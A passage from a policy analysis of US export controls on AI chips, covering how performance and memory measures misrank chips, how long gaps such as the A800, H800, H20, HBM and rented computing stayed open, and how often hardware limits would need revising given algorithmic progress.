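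Sparsity is less of a problem so far. Nvidia's sparse speeds apply only when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. The rule ignores these speeds, which is reasonable because developers seldom train large models this way. If sparse training became common, a chip that was fast only with sparse data would score too low. BIS could then count sparse speeds too, perhaps at less than full value because the benefit varies. In 4-bit arithmetic, sparsity doubles the B200's speed but adds only about a third to Blackwell Ultra's.

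### Why TPP can rank two chips wrongly

Memory causes larger errors. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially all the parameters in use from memory. It does only about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, so it often spends most of its time waiting for data.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 48 times a second, which limits it to 48 tokens a second for one user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens a second. The H20, the reduced chip that Nvidia made for China, has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit is 57 tokens a second. The next table gives the same calculation for other chips.

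| Chip | TPP | TPP relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 3.35 | 1 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 69 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 114 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 3.5 | 8 | 2.4 | 114 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 8.9 | 19.2 | 5.7 | 274 |

TPP ranks the H20 and the H100 in the wrong order for this task and doesn't distinguish the H100 from the H200. The Vanguard USA reports a figure of 750 chips for 12 million TPP, which applies equally to the H100 and the H200. The B300's extra 4-bit arithmetic doesn't help when the chip serves only one user.

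Serving many users at once makes bandwidth matter less, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. With about 37 users, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic units, roughly 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it at around 44 users and continues to gain until there are nearly 300. But the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, so long conversations keep bandwidth important even on a busy system.

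When a chip trains a model or reads a user's prompt, it processes many tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic for each parameter it reads than when it generates an answer. TPP is a reasonable guide to this work. BIS designed its 2022 and 2023 thresholds mainly with training in mind, and the H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. TPP became a worse measure as developers began to use more computing to run models, including for the long chains of reasoning that many models now write before answering.

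Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubled about every 2.6 years among Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. They calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only twice as high.

The list omitted Nvidia's H20 because its thresholds measured processing performance but not memory. The chip's TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which one part of paragraph b of entry 3A090 began, and its performance density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 in the other part. Lowering the TPP threshold to 2,300 would have covered the H20, but Nvidia could have switched off a few more arithmetic units and kept all the memory. Lowering the density threshold to 2.9 would have also covered the L20, another Nvidia chip for China, which has a density of 3.1 but less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth.

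Fixing this failure requires a measure of memory. Paragraph c doesn't provide one, because it controls HBM sold separately but excludes HBM already packaged with a processor. BIS introduced a suitable measure in January 2026. Its new policy on chips such as the H200 set ceilings of 6,500 gigabytes a second for total DRAM bandwidth and 21,000 for TPP. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM and in most computers. But the bandwidth ceiling only affects how officials review licence applications, and doesn't add chips with a low TPP to the control list.

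### Memory that is not HBM

A measure based on today's memory can also go stale. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as a compromise between SRAM and ordinary DRAM. SRAM, which is built into processors, is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. Ordinary DRAM is cheap and compact but slow to deliver data. SemiAnalysis says all the leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, but some other companies have chosen different types of memory.

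The American company Groq built its first accelerator with 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. Groq states a memory bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second for the chip, 24 times the H100's. A 70-gigabyte model needs more than 300 of these chips, but together they can produce text very quickly. Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor from almost an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a stated bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second.

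The HBM entry covers neither product, and a limit on DRAM bandwidth would miss them too. The TPP threshold of 4,800 still covers both. Groq's chip performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 6,000, and the Cerebras processor scores far higher. But Groq's margin is small for a chip that generates text so well. A similar chip with the same memory and somewhat fewer operations a second could fall below the threshold, leaving only the density limits to restrict it.

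Accelerators can also use GDDR, the DRAM found on graphics cards. Wevolver calculates that one version gives a card 1,008 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, more than a single stack of HBM3. The card needs twelve memory chips of about 170 square millimetres each, so the density is only about 0.5 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a quarter of the HBM limit. This makes sense for a list that aims not to cover gaming hardware. Newer cards reach about 1,800 gigabytes a second, over half the bandwidth of an H100, which carries five HBM stacks. But GDDR would need far too much room to match the latest accelerators.

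Some AI work hardly needs fast memory. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator that uses GDDR memory and reads long prompts while other chips generate the answer. A memory threshold would be a poor measure of chips that read prompts, and TPP would be a poor measure of chips that generate answers. As designers specialise, a list needs a separate limit on each quantity and needs to cover any chip that exceeds either one, because requiring a chip to exceed both would exempt chips that are very good at only one stage.

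Bonding memory directly onto a processor makes it harder to tell the two products apart. AMD already does this with SRAM in some ordinary processors. The extra layer triples the fast memory shared by eight cores to 96 megabytes, with a bandwidth of more than 2 terabytes a second. For DRAM, the notes to the HBM entry exclude a package that combines memory and logic if its main function is processing. An official therefore has to decide by purpose, rather than performance, whether a product is a memory chip with some logic or a processor with some memory.

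BIS could cover all these designs by measuring the total bandwidth between a processor and its memory, whatever the type. But unless the rule also set a minimum memory capacity, it would catch AMD's gaming and server processors, which have high bandwidth by that measure. The minimum would be hard to choose because Groq's chip has only about two and a half times as much fast memory as the AMD example, and its usefulness comes from linking hundreds of chips together.

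### Chiplets and the area rule

Lithography machines can print a pattern on at most about 858 square millimetres, which normally limits the size of a die and until recently also limited the size of a chip. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes a chip's computing power as roughly its transistor density multiplied by its area. Advanced packaging removes the limit on area because the connections between separate dies, often called chiplets, are now nearly as good as those within a single die. Nvidia's B200 combines two dies of close to the maximum size.

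Using chiplets doesn't avoid the TPP threshold, because exporters add up all the processing units in the package. CSET pointed out that splitting a product into weaker pieces on one circuit board doesn't avoid it either. But chiplets do affect performance density, because they let a designer put much more silicon in one product.

Under the 2023 limits, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 escaped paragraph b only if its density was below 1.6, which required more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. No single die could be that large, so the rule covered every single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more. But a package with two large dies can get below the density limit.

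Such a product would be expensive because it would use nearly twice the H100's silicon to deliver less than a third of its TPP. But the cost may not deter a company that badly wants to keep a market. The H20 used a die the size of the H100's to deliver 15 per cent of its TPP. The result would be an omission that BIS could repair by removing the density condition for data-centre chips above a new TPP threshold.

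The area rule also depends on how the manufacturer made each die. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) notes that one package can combine chiplets from different vendors and manufacturing processes. AMD's MI300X, for example, has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimetres each that hold cache and connections. Its TPP is about 20,900, which gives a density of 23 if only the compute dies are counted and 9 if all twelve are.

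All twelve dies count, because AMD used non-planar transistors for all of them. If it had made the lower dies with an older planar process, their area would not count and the performance density would be 23. This exclusion stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's performance density by adding cheap, old silicon. But the rule treats all non-planar processes alike, although a 14-nanometre process from the mid-2010s fits far fewer transistors into the same area than the latest ones. This is a failure of the measure itself, so changing the density limit would not fix it.

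One alternative is to count transistors. In January 2025 BIS adopted an estimated transistor count for the whole package, with a basic limit of 30 billion, to help chip manufacturers decide which orders needed closer checks. The H100 has 80 billion. A transistor count works well for chiplets and mixed processes, but it reflects little of what the transistors do, so a large network chip could have as many as an accelerator.

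Stacking dies affects the two area formulas differently. Performance density uses the area of every logic die, so stacking two of them doesn't change the result. Memory bandwidth density uses the area of the package or stack, so a taller HBM stack holds more data without raising the measured density, unless its bandwidth also rises. Capacity matters because it determines how large a model a chip can hold, and a separate limit in gigabytes would be simple to add.

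### Whole racks

Fast links between chips weaken any limit that applies to one chip at a time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, mostly with optical cables, so they can work together on one model. The next table compares it with Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, using outside estimates for the Ascend.

| Quantity | CloudMatrix 384 | Blackwell Ultra rack |
|---|---|---|
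| TPP per chip | 12,800 | 60,000 |
| 16-bit speed of the system (teraflops) | 307,000 | 180,000 |
| TPP of the system | 4.9 million | 4.3 million |
| Memory bandwidth of the system (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 |

One Ascend has about a fifth of the TPP of one Blackwell Ultra, but Huawei's 384-chip system is 70 per cent faster in 16-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell Ultra rack and has twice the memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's earlier Blackwell rack, which matters less where electricity is plentiful. The totals assume that every chip is busy all the time, which is harder to achieve with 384 chips than with 72.

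The US threshold of 4,800 is low enough to cover both chips. A declaration list with a threshold of 16,000 would omit the Ascend and therefore the whole CloudMatrix system. Lowering the threshold would fix that case, but the general problem is a measure failure, because a per-chip score can't show how many chips work together or how well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the US controls assume buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips but don't provide a way to stop them.

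The 2022 rule's threshold for links, 600 gigabytes a second, failed because the rule covered only chips that reached both that threshold and the TPP threshold. A threshold on links alone would avoid this problem, but it would also cover network equipment and ordinary servers unless the rule added a test of purpose.

The November 2026 rule on remote access instead adds up TPP across chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit of 12 million applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share computing resources or workloads. Splitting the same capacity among weaker chips or smaller linked buildings therefore does not avoid the limit, provided the chips are on the list.

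The same rule relies less on measurement for chip manufacturing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that manufacturers and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of calculating density from chiplets, but it can delay harmless products. Designers based in Israel, for instance, cannot qualify as authorised and need specific approval.

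A data-centre limit based on total TPP has the same weaknesses as the per-chip measure. A limit of 12 million TPP would allow about 750 H200s, 200 Blackwell Ultra chips or 86 Rubins. The H200s would have a combined memory bandwidth of 3,600 terabytes a second, compared with about 1,600 for either of the newer groups. A data centre using the older H200s could therefore generate more than twice as much text for some users under the same limit.

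## How long did gaps in the US AI chip rules last?

BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October 2022 and has since made five main sets of changes, one every ten months on average.

| Date | What BIS changed | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Created entries 3A090 and 4A090, with limits on processing and link speed for chips going to China | – |
| 17 October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test, set new limits on TPP and performance density, and required licences for many more countries | 12.3 |
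| 2 December 2024 | Added HBM sold separately from a processor | 13.5 |
| 15–16 January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule and a rule on checks by chip manufacturers | 1.4 |
| 15 January 2026 | Eased the review of licences to China for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth | 12.0 |
| 19 November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, and withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule | 10.1 |

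The first three dates are when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules, and the others are when the rules appeared in the Federal Register. The table leaves out minor amendments, such as an April 2026 rule in which BIS postponed a deadline for chip manufacturers.

Only two of the five later rounds changed the limits that define the hardware. The October 2023 rule rewrote the limits for chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the memory. The January 2025 manufacturing rule, which the bureau described as help with due diligence, required chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled unless they could show otherwise.

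The AI Diffusion Rule had little effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

### The January 2026 revision

The January 2026 revision loosened the rules rather than closing a gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below both limits. It came five weeks after President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

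BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP of 20,919 is 0.4 per cent below the ceiling.

The conditions make it hard to design a new chip that fits just below the ceiling. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant must explain any change to its specifications since launch. Shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. None of these conditions applied to the chips that Nvidia designed for China after the 2022 and 2023 rules.

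### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both its processing limit and its link speed limit. The A100 just exceeded the first and exactly matched the second, which Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse a licence to export chips above both limits to China.

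Nvidia knew roughly where the limits would be before the rule came out, because the government had told it in a letter of 26 August 2022 to stop selling China the A100, the H100 and comparable chips without a licence. In early November, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was already making the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, an H100 with its links slowed to the same rate, became public in March 2023. Both chips were as fast as the originals in the short number formats used for AI.

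BIS announced the fix on 17 October 2023 and planned to apply it a month later. The government then told Nvidia that the restrictions on its data-centre chips would apply from 23 October. By that date the A800 had been public for eleven and a half months and the H800 for seven.

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the short notice it had given in 2022. It argued that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. But the gap gave buyers of AI chips about a year to place orders. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The 2023 rule blocked most of the orders for 2024.

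The research firm Omdia estimated that the same four companies received about 125,000 H100-family chips in 2023. The H800 was the only version Chinese buyers could lawfully get. Neither this estimate nor the A800 figure covers smaller buyers, so the true totals were probably higher. Based on TPP, the A800 orders were equivalent to about 32,000 H100s and the H800 estimate to 125,000. The H800 may therefore have added about four times as much computing power as the A800, even though its gap was shorter.

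The Chinese company Baichuan trained its Baichuan 2 models, released in September 2023, on 1,024 A800s. The best-known model trained on H800s is DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, fourteen months after BIS closed the gap. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of the chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. Moonshot AI also used H800s to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025.

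The slower links did reduce the computing power available to DeepSeek. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 for moving data between chips, though they would also have used some of an unrestricted chip's capacity for this. The company still produced a model that competed with leading American ones, which supports BIS's conclusion that link speed was a poor way to separate dangerous chips from harmless ones.

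### The H20

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" in the 2023 rule: weaker chips, near the new limits, that companies could export only after notifying the government. For shipments to China, officials had 25 days to review the notice. In principle, BIS would learn of a product designed to avoid the main limits before anyone shipped it.

The H20 was also just below the grey zone, so Nvidia didn't have to notify anyone. The chip's specifications became public in November 2023, about three weeks after the rule, and large deliveries began in the spring of 2024. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The lag was 17 months from when the specifications became public and about a year from the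 first large deliveries.

The letter used the memory measure that entry 3A090 lacked. AMD received a similar letter about its MI308. Such letters can take effect at once, but they bind only the companies that receive them, so another designer reading the public list would not have known that memory bandwidth mattered. But in July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and it issued the first ones in August.

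Chinese companies bought far more H20s than A800s or H800s. SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each. Nvidia reported another $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the letter arrived, which at those prices is about 370,000 chips, bringing the total to around 1.4 million.

Together, 1.4 million H20s have the TPP of about 210,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.7 million. TPP is the better guide for training, and memory bandwidth matters more for generating text.

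Companies used H20s mainly to run models, and no leading developer has documented training a major model mainly on them. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their H20 orders because of customer demand for DeepSeek's models. H20s may also have helped with the later stages of training, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the better ones, but outsiders can't tell how much they were used for this.

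### Memory before December 2024

BIS restricted finished accelerators 26 months before it restricted the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that a Chinese manufacturer needed to build its own. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that controls on AI hardware had focused on processors until the rule of 2 December 2024. Exporters had until the end of that month to comply.

BIS could already have known about HBM, since Nvidia's V100 had used it in 2017. Chinese buyers also had warning before the gap closed. Bloomberg reported at the end of July 2024 that the government was considering restrictions on HBM. A week later, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other companies were stockpiling it, and that China had accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

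SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had acquired about 13 million memory stacks. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, with a combined TPP equal to about 1.3 million H100s. Huawei also needed processor dies, so 1.6 million is an upper limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through other companies. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would supply about a million chips before any production losses. Huawei could get more dies from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

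Huawei could not lawfully receive the TSMC dies, so its getting them was not the result of a gap in the list. TSMC had apparently believed it was working for a different customer, and BIS responded with the January 2025 rule on manufacturers' checks. The HBM sales, however, were generally lawful, and the dies and HBM were much more valuable together than either would have been alone.

In May 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It didn't say where the chips' memory came from. China produced hardly any HBM when the chips were made, so the memory was almost certainly foreign.

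The new entry excluded HBM already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis described companies exploiting this exclusion by attaching HBM to a cheap logic chip with weak solder, so that the buyer could later remove and reuse the memory. If that account is right, some HBM kept reaching China after the gap had officially closed.

### Rented computing

BIS had long treated renting chips abroad as outside its rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS published its opinions on cloud computing in 2009 and 2011.

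Soon after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first chip rule, a commenter on the rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were already using data centres abroad.

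The 2023 rule restricted chips for Chinese-owned cloud providers outside China, but renting from a provider that wasn't Chinese-owned still appeared to be lawful. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips this way, including in Southeast Asia. The new restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026, 49 months after the first chip rule and 37 months after BIS acknowledged the problem. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to the restricted companies have another 90 days to obtain a licence.

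Technical difficulty doesn't explain the delay. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres, but the government abandoned it without replacing it. BIS also supported a bill that would have given the agency authority over remote access, but Congress didn't pass it. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government.

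Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). But those imports also served other customers, and smugglers probably diverted some to China. Individual cases give some idea of the scale. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit BIS later set.

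The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used of those that developers can download. Neither company has said which models it trained there or on how many chips, so this evidence is weaker than DeepSeek's own account of its H800s.

The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP. Only computing power that the restricted companies can use counts towards the limit, so a much larger data centre can serve them without a licence if their share stays below the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

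The limit is low, but it still allows a substantial training run. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, and the limit is a little over a third of that. In principle, 757 H100s could do the same 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months instead of two.

The rule also leaves part of the gap open. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so its text does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre there, as the National Law Review points out.

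### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS says part of this gap never existed. The 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country. In November 2026 BIS said this had always included chips for a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing. It said the rule also covered chips that such a company had bought, directly or indirectly, even if someone else received them. According to Holland & Knight, companies that had interpreted the rule more narrowly were told to disclose any violations voluntarily.

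The wording gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some support, because a chip bought with a Chinese company's money and installed for its use is arguably "for" that company, whoever owns the building. BIS also explained in 2023 that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from continuing to train models by setting up servers abroad.

But the same document is evidence against BIS's reading. As an example of a company the control was meant to reach, BIS gave a Chinese-owned cloud provider outside China, not a Chinese customer of a Malaysian provider. BIS also asked cloud companies for comments on further regulation of remote access. It would be unlikely to say it was still evaluating a response if it thought it had just restricted the largest users.

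The National Law Review objects that the new interpretation is retroactive and notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing as a service. WilmerHale says BIS may lack the legal authority even for parts of the new rule, since BIS had supported a bill to expand that authority. The claim about renters is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote at the time, though the one about chips that a Chinese company bought is plausible.

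If BIS is right, the gap for majority renters closed in November 2023, after 13 months, and the next three years were a failure of enforcement. A company using half of a data centre or less would still have been outside the control, even though half of a large facility could hold thousands of chips.

### What caused the gaps

The table measures the chip gaps from when each product became public, and the other two gaps from the October 2022 rule. The quantities are rough estimates.

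| Gap | Opened | Closed | Months | Quantity | Notable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11.5 | 100,000 or more | Baichuan 2 |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 | 125,000 or more | DeepSeek-V3 |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 | About 1.4 million | None documented |
| HBM | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 | About 13 million stacks | Pangu Ultra MoE |
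| Rented computing | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 | Unknown | Qwen models, reportedly |

Strictly, a gap counts as staleness only if it opened because the technology changed. One test is whether the gap would have opened even if nobody had been trying to avoid the rule.

The A800 and H800 fail this test. Nvidia made them by slowing the links on chips the rule already covered, and had no technical reason to do so. Progress made the gap more serious, since the H800 had more than three times the TPP of the A100, the chip BIS had based the 2022 limits on. But the ordinary H100 exceeded both limits, so the rule would have covered Nvidia's normal improvements.

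The HBM and remote-access gaps have a different cause. The memory and the cloud services existed before October 2022, but the first rule didn't cover them.

The H20 is harder to classify. Nvidia designed it to fall below the limits, so the chip itself did not result from technical progress. But it became more important after the rule came out, because OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and other developers soon released similar models. This shift made TPP a worse guide to a chip's importance, and would have done so even if Nvidia had never made the H20.

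Ageing alone therefore caused none of the gaps, though it made one worse. BIS had a complete description of the A100 in 2022, but a chip designer still found a way round the rule within weeks.

A gap's cause also seems to affect how long it lasts. The government closed the three chip gaps in 7 to 17 months, while the two routes the rules didn't cover stayed open for 26 and 49 months. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because officials could deal with a chip by changing an existing limit or sending a letter. For rented computing, they first had to decide whether they had the power to regulate it.

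Ageing in the strict sense is more likely to make this list cover chips it was not intended to control. BIS expected this in 2023, so it exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were not meant for data centres. But that limit was already too low for Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300. By the end of 2023, Nvidia had announced a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

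## How often would an AI hardware list need revising?

A list of AI hardware has to exempt small amounts, because nobody can inspect every computer. This is safe as long as dangerous work needs much more computing capacity than the list exempts. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, so the gap between the two shrinks even if nobody breaks a rule.

The formula below, and the intervals that follow from it, are this reference's own estimates. Let M be the capacity that dangerous work needs, divided by the capacity that the list exempts. Let r be the factor by which the exempt capacity becomes more useful each year. After t years it is rᵗ times as useful as at the start, and the margin is gone when rᵗ equals M:

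t = ln M / ln r

If dangerous work needs ten times the exempt capacity and usefulness triples every year, the margin lasts 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

Officials can't use all of that time, because a new limit takes time to bring into force. If they choose a limit using current evidence and it takes effect L years later, it is then safe for only t − L years, so that is the longest safe interval between revisions. If L is more than half of t, officials must start each revision before the previous one takes effect. If L is longer than t, every new limit is already too high when it takes effect.

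| Growth in usefulness a year | Tenfold margin lasts (years) | Longest interval if a revision takes 6 months | Longest interval if a revision takes 12 months | Margin lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 | 53 months | 47 months | 4% |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 19 months | 13 months | 9% |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 9 months | 3 months | 14% |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 4 months | None is short enough | 21% |
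| 60-fold | 0.6 | Under 1 month | None is short enough | 29% |

The US government took 7 to 17 months to close the three gaps in its chip controls. At sixfold growth a year, a 17-month delay would use up a tenfold margin.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The growth rates in the table come from competing estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers can't observe this progress directly, so they usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computing doesn't account for, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains.

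The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covered hundreds of language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Standard tests of AI models soon become too easy, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones, so the paper combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. It estimates the effect of extra computing from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each 2.7-fold (more precisely, e-fold) increase in computing. Among leading models, the ability obtained from a fixed amount of computing rose by 0.297 points a year. That yearly gain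 is equivalent to 1.77 e-fold increases in computing (0.297 divided by 0.168), which multiply to about a sixfold increase.

The result depends heavily on those three families. Llama 2 alone implies fourfold progress a year and Llama 3.1 alone twentyfold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the most efficient models at each date rather than the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

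The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The post estimates how quickly the computing needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. The weighted average is a sixtyfold reduction a year, and the median is sixteenfold. The post's forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

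In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score might fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated progress in algorithms. A small developer can, for instance, train its model on text written by a larger model. The distinction matters less to an inspector, because a hidden cluster that can produce a dangerous model is a problem whether its owner has a better algorithm or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. It puts the yearly gain at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

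Small clusters may benefit much less from better algorithms. The 2024 analysis implied that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much extra computing the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others from the literature for less than another factor of ten, so the total was below 100 over eleven years, or at most 1.5 times a year. In a separate analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

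Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth as much computing as an older design to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017.

Relying on the 1.6-fold rate for a hardware list would be risky, though, because the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. A cluster of 16 H100s could train a model more than a thousand times larger in six months. Such a cluster is small compared with a modern data centre, but big enough to gain from methods that need scale. Sixfold seems the most reasonable rate to plan for, because it is the central estimate of the broadest recent analysis and falls between the historical rate and the catch-up rates. With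 a tenfold margin and revisions that take six months, officials would need a new limit about every nine months.

### What the entry counts

That interval applies to a limit on total computing capacity. Other kinds of entry age for other reasons.

A list of named chips needs an amendment as soon as a new chip goes on sale. A list that names the H100, H200 and B200 would need one for Blackwell Ultra and another for Rubin about a year later.

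A limit on the number of chips becomes looser as each chip gets faster. If a government had exempted groups of up to 16 accelerators in 2022, the exemption would have covered 16 H100s at first and 16 Rubins by 2026, which have the TPP of about 141 H100s. Faster chips alone would have used up nearly all of a tenfold safety margin in those four years. With better algorithms as well, the margin would have been gone much sooner.

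A spending limit becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, somewhat above Epoch AI's figure of 1.32-fold. The table combines each of these rates with sixfold algorithmic progress.

| What the entry limits | Hardware growth a year | Tenfold margin, hardware alone (years) | Tenfold margin with algorithms (years) |
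|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Spending on chips | 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Total computing capacity | None | No ageing | 1.3 |
| Number of centrifuges | 1.09-fold | 28 | Does not apply |
| Total SWU | None | No ageing | Does not apply |

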